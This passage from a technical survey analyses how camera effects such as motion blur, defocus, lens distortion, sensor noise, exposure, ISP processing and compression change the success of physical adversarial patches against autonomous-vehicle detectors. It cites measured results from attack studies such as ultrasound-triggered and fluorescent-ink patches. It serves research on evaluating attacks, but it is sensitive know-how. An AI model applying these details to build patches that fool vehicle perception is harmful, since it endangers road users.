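Row-by-row readout (rolling shutter) matters much more when the light flickers. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack with LEDs that flicker at a rate close to the camera's row timing. Different rows record different phases of the flicker, so stripes appear across the sign in the image. A simulator that computes all rows at the same instant cannot reproduce this attack. For an ordinary printed patch in steady light, rolling shutter is probably the least important of the motion effects.

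### Defocus, temperature and the windscreen

If the sensor sits a distance *δ* from the point of sharpest focus behind a lens with f-number *N*, each point in the scene spreads into a disc of diameter *δ*/*N*. With an f/2 lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, an error of 10 micrometres produces a disc 1.7 pixels across. A disc of diameter *c* multiplies the contrast of stripes with period *p* by this factor, in which *J*₁ is a standard mathematical function (a Bessel function):

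$$\left|\frac{2J_1(\pi c/p)}{\pi c/p}\right|$$

Under the 1.7-pixel defocus disc, stripes with a period of 8 pixels keep 95% of their contrast, and those with a period of 4 pixels keep 80%. A focus error of 30 micrometres widens the disc to 5 pixels, and the 8-pixel stripes then keep 59%. Motion blur of the same length removes more contrast, but defocus weakens stripes in every direction and is just as strong at noon as at night, so a daytime simulation may need to include defocus even if it can safely omit motion blur.

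The distance to the patch has little effect on focus for a wide-angle camera. When an object moves from far away to a distance *Z*, the point of focus shifts by *F*²/*Z*, where *F* is the focal length. For the example camera, with a focal length of 2.9 mm, the shift is 0.6 micrometres at 15 metres, which blurs each point into a disc only 0.1 pixels across. With four times the focal length, the shift is 16 times as large and the disc is 1.5 pixels across. This is consistent with the long-range lenses that Sahin describes, which are sharp only from 41 or 51 metres outwards. A simulated depth-of-field effect therefore suits a long-range camera better than a wide-angle one.

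Temperature, assembly and the windscreen can each cause a focus error, but they leave different traces in the image:

- Heat and cold move the point of focus, so the same camera can be sharp in the morning and soft after an hour in the sun.
- An assembly error stays with one camera for its whole life. If the sensor is tilted, one side of the image is softer than the other, and the attack may depend on which side of the road the patch is on.
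- A windscreen is curved and tilted, and can act as a very weak lens. If its focal length is 15 metres, it shifts the focus as much as moving a distant object to 15 metres, so it costs the wide camera 0.1 pixels and the long-range camera 1.5. It can also focus vertical and horizontal lines at slightly different depths, which makes the loss of contrast depend on the direction of the stripes.

Researchers can work out how much defocus to simulate in a patch test by photographing a test chart through the windscreen with the camera they want to imitate. They can then choose the size of the simulated disc to match the contrast they measure at the patch's own stripe widths. These measurements can replace the errors of 10 and 30 micrometres, which are only examples. Ben Mrad's finding about extreme temperatures does not establish how many pixels of defocus to use.

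### Lens distortion towards the image edge

A pinhole camera keeps the shape of a flat patch that squarely faces the car's direction of travel, wherever the patch appears in the image, but a wide-angle lens distorts it. In the simplest fisheye model, a ray at angle *θ* from the axis lands *fθ* pixels from the image centre, instead of the pinhole camera's *f* tan *θ*. This scales the pinhole image of the patch by cos² *θ* along the line to the image centre and by *θ*/tan *θ* across it. For a patch at camera height, 3 metres to the side, the first factor changes the width and the second the height.

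| Distance ahead | Angle from the axis | Width compared with pinhole | Height compared with pinhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 11° | 96% | 99% |
| 5.2 m | 30° | 75% | 91% |
| 3 m | 45° | 50% | 79% |

With a forward camera and a roadside patch, lens distortion barely changes the patch's shape until the car has nearly reached it. At 20 m/s, the car travels from 5.2 to 3 metres away in 0.11 seconds, or about two frames at 20 frames per second. It takes 45 frames to travel from 60 to 15 metres away.

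A camouflaged car in the next lane, however, can stay near the edge of a wide-angle image for as long as both cars keep the same speed. If the attacker optimised the camouflage on pinhole images, it would then appear in a different shape from the one used in training for most of the encounter. If the ISP corrects the distortion, the shape is right again, but the correction stretches the compressed edge of the image and cannot recover fine detail the sensor did not record.

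Moving a patch towards the edge of a simulated image tests lens distortion only if the simulator models it. *AdvScene*, for example, varies the camera's orientation, focal scale and the position of the image centre, but lists no distortion coefficients among its variables.

### Drive tests of a patch that needs blur

Some attacks depend on blur. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a patch designed to stay harmless until an attacker directs ultrasound at the camera. The sound disturbs the motion sensor that controls image stabilisation, so the camera blurs the image. In simulation, with a blur strength of 8 pixels, the patch hid real objects from three detectors in 88.4% of cases and created false ones in 91.9%. A case counted only if the detector also behaved correctly without the blur. A simulated test without blur would miss this kind of attack.

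The researchers simulated blur by averaging shifted copies of an image. They first converted pixel values back into amounts of light, because a sensor adds up light, not finished pixel values. The direction of the blur mattered greatly. In one test, blur with a strength of 18 pixels triggered the patch in 54% to 97% of cases at angles from 15° to 75°, and never at angles from 105° to 165°.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether blur from ordinary driving would trigger the patch by accident. They drove at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and compared the footage with images to which they had added radial blur. The footage best matched a blur degree of about 0.02, at which none of 500 test images triggered the patch. At 0.1, which they equate with 200 to 300 km/h, 5.2% of the images did.

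Their measurement agrees well with the geometry. If the blur degree is the smear as a fraction of a point's distance from the image centre, it equals *vt*/*Z*. At 50 km/h with a 20 ms exposure, this is 0.02 for an object 14 metres ahead. At the same speed and exposure, it reaches 0.1 for an object 2.8 metres ahead. Applying a single blur degree to the whole image treats everything as equally far away, so it understates the smear on nearby patches and overstates it on distant ones.

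For the physical attack, Zhu and colleagues mounted a phone on the front of a small self-driving vehicle and approached the patch from about 15 metres at 5, 10 and 15 km/h. They scored each drive by the highest success rate in any run of 50, 100 or 150 consecutive frames. Over 50 frames, the hiding attack scored 100% and the creating attack 96% at every speed. Over 150 frames, the scores fell at 15 km/h, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of frames. At that speed the approach takes little more than three seconds, or about 100 frames at 30 frames per second, so the effect of speed can't be separated from that of the scoring method.

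The researchers also drove over brick, straight asphalt and an asphalt intersection. Vibration rarely triggered the patch, with a rate of 0.2% for hiding and 2.2% for creating. A phone with image stabilisation may have removed some of the shaking that a car camera without it would record. As a control, the researchers blurred the image with ultrasound while filming a stop sign without a patch. The detector missed the sign in at most 3.3% of the frames in any 150-frame run, so the blur alone did not hide the sign in the attack.

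### A fluorescent patch at four speeds

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ITPATCH*, report attack success at several vehicle speeds. They painted traffic signs with a fluorescent ink that is nearly invisible until lit by an ultraviolet lamp, and filmed the signs with a Tesla Model Y's cameras at 30 frames per second. The attack made the two detectors in the table, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, detect a sign that wasn't there, and made the four classifiers misclassify a real one.

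| Model | 0 km/h | 5 km/h | 10 km/h | 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98% | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91% | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| ResNet50 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| VGG13 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| CNN | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| GoogleNet | 100% | 93% | 87% | 83% |

Attack success fell with speed for every model, by 3 to 17 percentage points between standstill and 15 km/h. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the rapidly changing angle of the sign and reflections from the fluorescent material, rather than to motion blur. A moving car's camera also records the sign from many distances, and in their separate distance test, success was lower farther away. The brightness of the ink also depends on the lamp, which stood 2 metres from the sign.

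The geometry supports their doubt about blur. At 30 frames per second, an exposure cannot last longer than 33 ms. With the example camera moving at 15 km/h, the smear on a sign 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side is therefore at most 1.8 pixels, or 2.8 cm on the sign itself. The painted circle in their distance and lamp tests had a radius of 14 cm. If the speed test used a similar circle, this smear would soften its edge but leave most of its area unchanged. The smear is longer closer to the sign, so blur may have contributed, but the table does not show how much.

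### Moving cars seen from above

The earlier study by Du and colleagues compared parked and moving cars with printed patches on their roofs. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and divided the detector's average confidence with the patch by its average confidence without the patch, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For a grey car, the ratio was about 0.25 when parked and 0.34 when moving. For a white car, it was 0.29 when parked in the sun, 0.20 when parked in the shade and 0.29 when moving.

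The grey car's results suggest that movement weakened the patch slightly, but the white car's results show that lighting alone can make as large a difference. The moving cars passed through both sun and shade, so the study cannot separate the effects of movement and lighting. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also presents results for parked and moving cars, but they come from earlier work and match the values of Du and colleagues, so they do not count as a second experiment.

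### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of motion blur or rolling shutter on a printed patch. The closest is an experiment in *ARMOR*, which also concerns cars seen from above. Wang and colleagues considered it unsafe to drive real cars fast in a small area, so they put printed patches on the roofs of three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors.

The patch still worked on the blurred cars. An undefended detector's average confidence fell from 0.92 without the patch to 0.11 with it. For a detector with extra training on images from the original street, it fell from 0.95 to 0.23. With a full-size car in that street, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.01 for the undefended detector and from 0.96 to 0.38 for the one with extra training. Wang and colleagues had trained the patch on random changes of size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise,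 but not on blur, so a patch can still work under some motion blur without being trained for it.

It is unknown how much the blur weakened the patch, because the experiment has no run with the same toy cars standing still and the length of the smear in pixels is not reported. The toy and full-size tests also differ in the car, the scene and the size of the patch. A third detector, trained with *ARMOR*'s own defence partly on images with blacked-out backgrounds, had a confidence of 0.92 in cars without a patch in the street, but only 0.65 in the blurred toy test. A blurred run without a patch is therefore necessary, since without it a reader could attribute part of the drop to the patch.

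Other recent work includes movement but very little or no blur. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a printed patch on a standing pedestrian, filmed with an iPhone from inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector reliably found the person with a blank sheet of paper but missed the person with the printed patch. In the roadside example, even a 20 ms exposure at that speed would smear the patch by only half a pixel. The test included no second speed for comparison.

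*MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) optimises a clothing pattern for pedestrians walking through reconstructed street scenes. It models motion as changes in pose, path and visibility between frames. The method also penalises large differences in detection score between neighbouring frames, so that the person does not keep reappearing to the detector. The method does not simulate exposure time or row-by-row readout, so each frame shows the pedestrian frozen at one instant.

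## What do noise, exposure, colour processing and compression do to an adversarial pattern?

Overexposure has the clearest measured effect. In an indoor test with a fixed exposure time, a printed patch stopped working once the image became so bright that pixels clipped at their maximum value. Sensor noise in daylight is much too weak to hide a patch. Compression can defeat some patches, but most driver-assistance cameras probably send uncompressed frames to the detector. Compression therefore matters mainly when researchers test a patch on recorded video.

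### Noise in bright and dim light

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average collects a few more or a few less in any one frame. The variance of this shot noise equals the average number of electrons. The electronics add read noise, which is equally strong in every pixel. The standard camera model of the European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), adds the two variances, plus a small rounding error from digitisation. Without the rounding error, a pixel with an average signal of *S* electrons and a read noise of *R* electrons has this noise *σ* and signal-to-noise ratio:

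$$\sigma = \sqrt{S + R^2}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S + R^2}}$$

With a read noise of 3 electrons, a bright pixel with a signal of 5,000 electrons has 71 electrons of noise, or 1.4% of the signal. A dim pixel with a signal of 100 electrons has 10.4 electrons of noise, or 10% of the signal.

*DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025) models the number of electrons as proportional to the light in the scene, the exposure time and the pixel's area, and inversely proportional to the square of the f-number. A dim street has about 1,000 times less light than a sunny one, but CARLA's 2026 code also makes the exposure about 160 times longer, increasing it from 0.12 to 20 ms. A part of a pattern that yields 5,000 electrons at noon would then yield about 800 at night, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 28, which is noisier but still clearly readable.

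Noise also averages out over neighbouring pixels, because each pixel's random error is independent of the others. A 4 × 4-pixel square of uniform colour contains 16 readings, so its average has a quarter of the noise of a single pixel. Noise should therefore harm pixel-sized detail more than coarse shapes. Row noise is an exception. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models it as a random shift that all pixels in a row share. Averaging along the row does not reduce it, so it interferes most with horizontal stripes.

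### What gamma does to the noise

The ISP brightens dark tones with a gamma curve, which raises each linear brightness *x*, from 0 to 1, to the power 1/*γ*. *Image Restoration with Signal-dependent Camera Noise* (2012) gives 2.2 as the typical value of *γ* for sRGB. The slope of the curve determines how much it magnifies a small error:

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{1}{2.2}\,x^{\frac{1}{2.2}-1}, \qquad \frac{\text{slope at } 1\%}{\text{slope at } 50\%} = \left(\frac{0.50}{0.01}\right)^{0.545} \approx 8.5$$

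The same linear noise is therefore about 8.5 times stronger in the finished image at 1% brightness than at 50%. Adding equally strong noise everywhere in a finished image doesn't reproduce read noise, which is stronger in the dark areas. Attack researchers still use this method. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) scales the brightness of the finished image, adds Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere and clips the result.

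Unlike read noise, shot noise is weaker in dark areas, which cancels most of the magnification. The table combines both kinds of noise, again with a read noise of 3 electrons. It assumes that full white corresponds to 10,000 electrons in daylight and 1,000 when the camera amplifies the signal ten times as much.

| Electrons at full white | Noise at 50% brightness | Noise at 1% brightness |
|---|---|---|
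| 10,000 | 1.2 steps out of 255 | 1.5 steps |
| 1,000 | 3.8 steps | 6.2 steps |

Uniform noise is a fair approximation in the first row but a poor one in the second. The noise also has to get stronger as the light fades, which a fixed setting does not do. The ISP then changes it further. Demosaicing, denoising and sharpening make the noise in neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so EMVA's linear method excludes images that have been through any of these steps.

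*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) photographed an unchanged laboratory scene with three cameras every 30 seconds, found that most pixels differed between shots, and concluded that patches have to be trained in the physical world. The pixel count is weak support for this, because noise of only 1.2 steps in pixel value alone would change about three quarters of the values, and a detector may not respond to such small changes.

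### Exposure and clipped colours

Automatic exposure aims for a target average brightness in the whole frame or part of it. Suppose the target is 20% of full white, the street has an average brightness of 1 unit, and the sky has 6. The patch is small and consists of white areas of 4 units and dark ink of 0.2 units. With a gamma of 2.2, the same patch looks like this:

| Sky in the frame | White areas | Dark ink | Difference |
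|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 152 | 39 | 113 |
| 10% | 192 | 49 | 143 |
| None | 230 | 59 | 171 |

The patch has about 50% more contrast in the image when no sky is in view, although the patch and the light on it are unchanged. A large patch also changes the exposure. If a white poster fills a tenth of a frame without sky, the frame's average brightness rises from 1 to 1.3 units and the camera darkens everything, including the poster, by 23%.

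A longer exposure raises red, green and blue in the same proportion until one of them reaches its maximum and clips. Clipping changes the colour as well as the brightness. A camera might record an orange area as 80% red, 40% green and 10% blue. With 2.5 times as much exposure, red and green both reach 100% and blue reaches 25%, so the orange turns yellow. Still more exposure turns it white, and the pattern disappears.

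A patch's brightness in the image depends partly on which part of the frame the camera meters. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), a simulation study of ordinary car detection, found that metering mainly the centre worked about as well as combining several exposures, at light levels from 10 to 500 lux. Centre metering keeps the cars ahead well exposed, but a roadside patch is outside the centre and may clip. A simulator that meters the whole frame would give the same patch a different brightness.

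### Tunnel exits and merged exposures

Exposure control works from earlier frames, so it lags when the light changes suddenly. Morales and Habibi (2025), in *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, put the delay at a tunnel at one or two frames, but they did not measure it. At 36 frames per second, two frames last 56 ms, and a car at 20 m/s travels 1.1 metres in that time. A delay this short would hardly affect a patch that stays in view for several seconds. If the camera needed a second to adjust, the car would travel 20 metres, and a patch 15 metres beyond the exit could stay overexposed until the car had passed it. Researchers can measure the delay by switching on a bright lamp in front of the camera and counting the frames until the brightness settles.

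HDR cameras that merge exposures take the highlights from the short exposure, so the highlights are noisier. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and the long exposure is 16 times as long as the short one. An area just dark enough not to saturate the long exposure has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. A slightly brighter area has to come from the short exposure, which collected only about 625 electrons, so its ratio is about 25. The dark parts of a pattern can therefore be cleaner than the bright parts. *Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) uses a noise model of this kind to merge exposures with as little noise as possible.

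Ghosting can also misalign the pattern. The roadside patch from the motion examples moves 2.6 pixels in 10 ms when it is 15 metres ahead. If the camera takes the two exposures 10 ms apart and does not correct for motion, the light and dark parts of the pattern no longer line up.

### From the raw image to the colour image

**Demosaicing** limits fine colour detail. In a Bayer mosaic, the red pixels are two pixels apart in each direction, as are the blue pixels, so they cannot correctly record red or blue stripes that repeat more often than every four pixels. The ISP may fill the gaps with false colours. The example patch with stripes every 12.5 cm reaches this limit at 30 metres. Black and white stripes can be recorded at up to about 60 metres because every pixel responds to them. Rendered frames do not have this limit, so a simulated test can overstate the range of a pattern that relies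 on fine colour contrasts.

**Denoising** removes faint, fine texture. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) lists edge-preserving filters and filters that compare similar parts of the image as common denoising methods. Both spare strong edges, so a bold printed pattern should lose less than a subtle one. Plain averaging over three pixels, which gives a rough upper bound on the loss from a mild filter, leaves 80% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, but only 33% if they repeat every 4.

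**White balance** changes a pattern's colours but not its shapes. As *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) explains, the camera estimates the tint of the light and multiplies each colour channel by a factor that makes white surfaces look neutral. If the estimate assumes the scene is grey on average, a large patch in one strong colour can shift the estimate and tint the whole frame. White balance also can't restore a colour the light did not contain. Under a blue lamp, multiplying the weak red signal mostly amplifies its noise.

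In very dim light, a camera can give dark ink a purple tint. The camera first subtracts the sensor's black level, which is each pixel's reading without light. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, errors in this value are a main cause of purplish tones in dark areas. If the black level is wrong by 0.1% of the full range and the camera amplifies the image 100 times, the error grows to 10%. If white balance then doubles red and blue, the error rises to 20% in those two channels but stays at 10% in green, so black turns purple. Ordinary simulated noise cannot produce this shift because it averages out to zero.

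**Tone mapping** with a single curve strengthens differences between dark colours and weakens differences between bright ones, as gamma does with noise. Many HDR cameras instead adjust each region of the image separately, which reduces the contrast between large light and dark areas but keeps most of the contrast within each area. A patch with two big blocks of colour can therefore lose more contrast than one with a finer pattern.

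**Sharpening** has the opposite effect to averaging. A common method subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds the difference back. The table shows averaging and sharpening with a three-pixel average across the stripes and the difference added back at full strength.

| Stripe period | Contrast after averaging | Contrast after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 33% | 167% |
| 8 pixels | 80% | 120% |
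| 16 pixels | 95% | 105% |

Sharpening can partly offset blur. Night-time motion at 15 metres left the 8-pixel stripes with 45% of their contrast, and this sharpening filter would raise that to 54%. It also amplifies noise and cannot restore stripes that have vanished. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) notes that clipping and sharpening also introduce errors.

The order and strength of these steps differ between manufacturers. The differences are large enough that *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) could design attacks to work on one type of camera and not on others.

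### How compression changes a pattern

JPEG and many video codecs divide an image into small blocks and describe each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. In JPEG, each block has 8 × 8 pixels and 64 patterns. The encoder rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for finer patterns, so many of the weak fine patterns become zero.

A high-contrast pattern can survive JPEG compression. With the standard JPEG brightness table at quality 50, vertical stripes that line up with the compression blocks disappear if their brightness differs from the average by less than about 1 step out of 255 at a period of 8 pixels, 2 steps at 4 pixels, or 5 steps at 2.3 pixels. A black and white print has far more contrast than this. But the rounding in JPEG compression also alters the detail that survives, so a patch that depends on exact pixel values can fail even though it still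 looks intact.

Most video compression also stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, a format called 4:2:0. Colour stripes with a period under 4 pixels disappear, while brightness keeps its full resolution. The Bayer mosaic already imposes about the same limit on red and blue, so 4:2:0 removes little from a real camera's image but much more from a rendered frame.

Video codecs save further space by predicting each block from earlier frames and storing only the prediction error. Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks*, note that traditional codecs predict motion by shifting blocks sideways or up and down. Shifting cannot exactly reproduce the way a patch grows in the image as the car approaches, so the patch's fine detail depends on how much of the error the encoder keeps.

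### Whether a car's detector receives compressed frames

Most of the evidence suggests that a car's camera images are not compressed before they reach the model. Sakthi and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm write that developers compress their training data but generally run the finished model on uncompressed images. According to an undated answer in *lvds vs ethernet in adas cameras*, a thread on the chipmaker Texas Instruments' support forum, most driver-assistance cameras the company sees use FPD-Link, a direct cable connection that needs no compression. MIPI Alliance's *Meeting the connectivity challenge in next-generation automobiles* also describes such direct serial links as common. Both organisations have an interest in these links, but the data rates support their claims.

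*OASIS* (Wan, Park and Seok, 2026) describes Tesla's system as eight cameras, each recording 1280 × 960 pixels at 36 frames per second and 12 bits per pixel. With one raw value per pixel, each camera produces about 0.53 gigabits per second. The FPD-Link III circuit that the paper attributes to Tesla's cars carries 4 gigabits per second, so the raw images fit easily. Wan and colleagues also consider the widely used H.264 video codec unsuitable for real-time driving because it adds delay and uses too much energy.

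Some cameras, such as the one described in Bosch's *Features and functionality of the multi purpose camera generation 3*, classify objects themselves instead of sending images to a separate detector. Compressing the images that such a camera outputs would not affect detection, because the camera has already done it.

Cameras on ordinary car Ethernet are the main exception. Texas Instruments says that even a single video channel must be compressed at the source to fit. NXP, another chipmaker, advertises a system that sends 1.2-megapixel video at 30 frames per second over a 100-megabit link as a series of JPEG images. If the raw video has 12 bits per pixel, it must be compressed by at least four to one. NXP says that object detection hardly suffers at high quality settings. Fraunhofer HHI (2018), a German research institute, reported that the first vehicle models with its in-camera H.264 chip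 were already on sale. It is unclear whether those cars used the video for detection or only for display.

Compression is much more common once images leave the car or go into storage. *AdaptAV* (2026) used H.264 to send camera frames to a cloud server, which reduced 286 GB of driving data to 4.2 GB. Many patch studies film with phones, which also compress the video they record. A simulated test of a typical front camera can therefore leave out compression, but when the test is compared with recorded footage, the simulated images need the same compression as the footage.

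### Measured effects of brightness and hue

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh make the most direct comparison of digital and physical changes in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024). They placed a printed patch among household objects and filmed the scene with a webcam. The patch was meant to stop YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, from finding any of the objects. They measured mean average precision, a detection score that falls as the attack gets stronger.

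To test the effect of brightness, the researchers fixed the exposure time and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. Dimmer light hardly weakened the patch. In brighter light, the patch lost its effect when the image began to clip, and the detector scored as well as it did without a patch. When the researchers changed the brightness digitally instead, the patch worked equally well over the whole range, so a digital test would have missed the patch's failure in bright light.

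A car camera would shorten its exposure in the brighter room, so this test exaggerates how often clipping occurs on the road. The test applies best where exposure control fails, such as at a tunnel exit or in a scene with a sunlit patch beside a dark street.

In one example from the hue test, the detector scored 0.40 under a coloured lamp but only 0.14 when the researchers recoloured the image digitally, even though they had trained a small neural network to match the two images. The physical patch failed at lamp hues between 200 and 300 degrees, which are mostly blue and violet. When the hue was changed digitally, the patch's effect varied only slightly, between 150 and 200 degrees.

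A likely reason is that a coloured lamp can remove contrast that a hue slider keeps. Under a blue lamp, red ink reflects little light and looks almost as dark as black ink, so part of the pattern disappears. A hue slider turns the red into another colour that still stands out from the black. Much of this gap therefore comes from the lighting, not the camera. A simulator that calculates how the lamp lights the pattern before applying the camera model could reproduce this loss of contrast, if it also had the right ink colours and white balance.

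*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 printed patches, photographed with an iPhone 16 Pro at five light levels and three distances. The attacks weakened as the light grew stronger, which supports the direction Schack and colleagues had found but does not show that clipping was the cause. The phone's automatic processing could also have changed with the light. The 540 frames provide only 18 per patch to cover 15 combinations of light and distance and several viewing angles.

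A patch that has clipped to white can still lower a detector's confidence, because it covers part of the object. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, stuck patches and plain squares on a stop sign and filmed it with the camera of a small self-driving car. At 30 cm, the largest adversarial patches lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, and a plain white square of the same size by 0.27. At 60 cm, a large black square had a stronger effect than any of the adversarial patches. A test of exposure or noise therefore needs a plain square as a control, because an attack can otherwise appear to survive a camera effect that has erased its pattern.

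No study appears to vary sensor noise alone while testing a printed patch with a car camera. The calculations above suggest that sensor noise matters little in daylight, but they cannot show the light level at which a particular patch stops working.

### Measured effects of compression

Researchers first studied JPEG compression of patches as a defence. Mu (2024) explains in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* that patches concentrate fine, noisy detail, which compression damages more than the important parts of the image.

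The clearest recent measurements come from *DRIFT* (2026), which describes a patch that makes a robot-control model fail in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. At JPEG quality 75 or higher, the attack succeeded in 75–100% of cases in two of the four task groups and 38–94% in a third. At quality of about 50–60 or lower, success in these three groups fell to 0–12%.

Training the patch with JPEG compression partly restored its success rate, from 2% to 28.7% at quality 50. Patches against person detectors can be more resistant to compression. *DePatch* (2024) reports consistent performance under JPEG and attributes it to training with similar image changes. The effect of compression thus depends on how the attacker made the patch, so a result for one patch does not carry over to another.

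Ordinary detection tolerates compression well. Sakthi and colleagues compressed fisheye images from cars and traffic cameras at different values of the quantisation parameter, which runs from 0 (best quality) to 51 (worst). Below 20, the choice of codec made no significant difference to the detection score. At 30, the score fell by about 1% with two of the three encoding methods and by more than 2% with the third. Compression that barely affects the detection of clean objects may still weaken an adversarial patch.

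Researchers who record their own drives can measure the effect of compression directly. They can save the frames without loss, compress copies at several settings and run the same detector on each copy. The patch, the light and the motion are identical in every copy, so any difference in attack success rate comes from the compression.

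## Does the camera matter more for adversarial objects than for ordinary ones?

The camera probably matters more for adversarial objects, although the evidence comes from consumer cameras and computer screens rather than from cars on the road. Vision models usually recognise ordinary objects about equally well through different cameras, but the same change of camera or image processing can raise or lower an attack's success rate by tens of percentage points. A camera effect that barely changes results on ordinary images may therefore still need to be included in an attack test.

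### Ordinary perception with parts of the camera changed

Elmquist and colleagues judge a simulated camera's realism by how a perception algorithm responds to its images, and they used this standard to rank the parts of a camera model. Their main test was the cone course, which a one-sixth-scale vehicle drove in a laboratory. They rebuilt the course in the simulator Chrono with a calibrated lens model, 20 lights and the real camera's imperfect white balance. They then changed one part of the simulation at a time and trained separate copies of YOLOv5 Nano, a small detector, on the real images and on each simulated set.

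A second test compared frames from the video game GTA V with Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car. The game's scenery could not be changed, so the camera effects were applied to finished frames.

In both tests, the researchers grouped images with similar content and measured how much a model's scores differed between simulated and real groups. A smaller difference means the simulation predicts reality better. For comparison, they included EPE-GAN, a neural network that redraws rendered frames to look like photographs.

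| Change | Cone course | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | A pinhole view made the simulation much less realistic | Added distortion made the frames less realistic |
| White balance | Correct colours made a poor training set for the real camera | Matching Cityscapes helped in testing but hurt in training |
| Brightness | Little effect | No gain in testing beyond white balance, and hurt in training |
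| Noise | Little effect | Slightly less realistic in testing, almost no effect in training |
| Demosaicing | Little effect | Not tested |
| EPE-GAN | Closest to reality | Closest to reality |

The results for detectors trained on real images are the most relevant to attack tests, because developers normally train a car's detector on real photographs. On the cone course, the pinhole lens was the only camera change that made the simulation much less realistic for such a detector, probably because it gave the cones the wrong shape. White balance mattered for detectors trained on simulated images. A detector trained on correctly balanced simulated images did badly on real ones because the real camera's colours were off, so a good camera model has to reproduce the camera's faults.

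Of the camera changes in the city test, lens distortion and colour had the largest effects. The distortion came from the laboratory camera, not the camera used to record Cityscapes, so the result shows that the model is sensitive to distortion but not that a simulation should leave distortion out.

Noise had little effect. Its standard deviation was 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255. Elmquist and colleagues estimate that this is about five times the noise in their real city images, which they had shrunk to a width of 957 pixels. Noise in dim light is about 4 to 6 steps by the earlier calculation, so this result does not cover night driving.

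EPE-GAN brought the simulation closer to reality than any single camera change did, which suggests that the look of the virtual world matters more than any one part of the camera. Most of the detectors trained on simulated cones still scored 0.1 to 0.3 differently on real images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers consider that difference too large to have confidence in such a detector.

The study did not include motion blur, rolling shutter, defocus or compression, and it had no adversarial objects. Elmquist and colleagues warn that other tasks and algorithms may be sensitive to different parts of the camera.

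### Why an attack can be more sensitive

A detector can ignore noise and still react strongly to a pattern of the same strength. For a small change to an image, the detector's internal score *s* changes by roughly the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

Noise raises some pixels and lowers others at random, so most of the terms cancel. An attacker chooses each change so that all the terms push the score the same way. If all *n* weights have the same size *w*, and every pixel changes by about *σ*, the two effects are:

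$$|\Delta s|_{\text{noise}} \approx \sigma w\sqrt{n}, \qquad |\Delta s|_{\text{attack}} = \sigma w n$$

For a pattern of 100 × 100 pixels, *n* is 10,000 and the attack moves the score 100 times as far as the noise does. If the camera removes 30% of the pattern's contrast, the score moves back 30 times as far as noise of the original strength would move it. This calculation suits faint patterns. A bold printed patch changes the image too much for a simple sum to hold, so its sensitivity has to be measured in experiments.

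The detection threshold can also make an attack look more sensitive. Many detectors convert an internal score *z* into a confidence between 0 and 1 with this curve:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a detector reports only objects with a confidence above 0.25, and a change of camera lowers *z* by 1 for every pedestrian. The detector's confidence for a pedestrian in full view drops from 0.95 to 0.87, and it still reports a person. For a pedestrian with a patch, the same change in *z* lowers the confidence from 0.30 to 0.14, so the detector no longer reports that person.

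The threshold would make a distant or half-hidden pedestrian just as sensitive to the camera as one with a patch. To separate the threshold's effect from the fragility of the patch's pattern, researchers would need to photograph people who wear no patch but whom the detector finds with equally low confidence. The camera comparisons below lack this control.

### The same patches through six cameras

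*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ordinary cameras, a Sony and a Canon, with phones from Apple, Redmi, Huawei and Samsung. One person in the scene held a printed patch and another did not. The detector was YOLOv5, with the usual confidence threshold of 0.25.

Wei and colleagues photographed each patch five times with each camera in each of four sessions, for 20 photographs per camera and patch. An attack counted as successful only if the detector missed the person completely, so a box around half of the body meant the attack had failed.

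The researchers tested the patches AdvPatch (2019), T-SEA (2023) and their own Camera-Agnostic Patch. They trained their patch with an ISP proxy, a neural network that imitates an ISP. During training, a second optimisation kept adjusting the proxy's settings to weaken the patch. They also tested two other versions of their patch, one trained without the proxy and one trained with random proxy settings.

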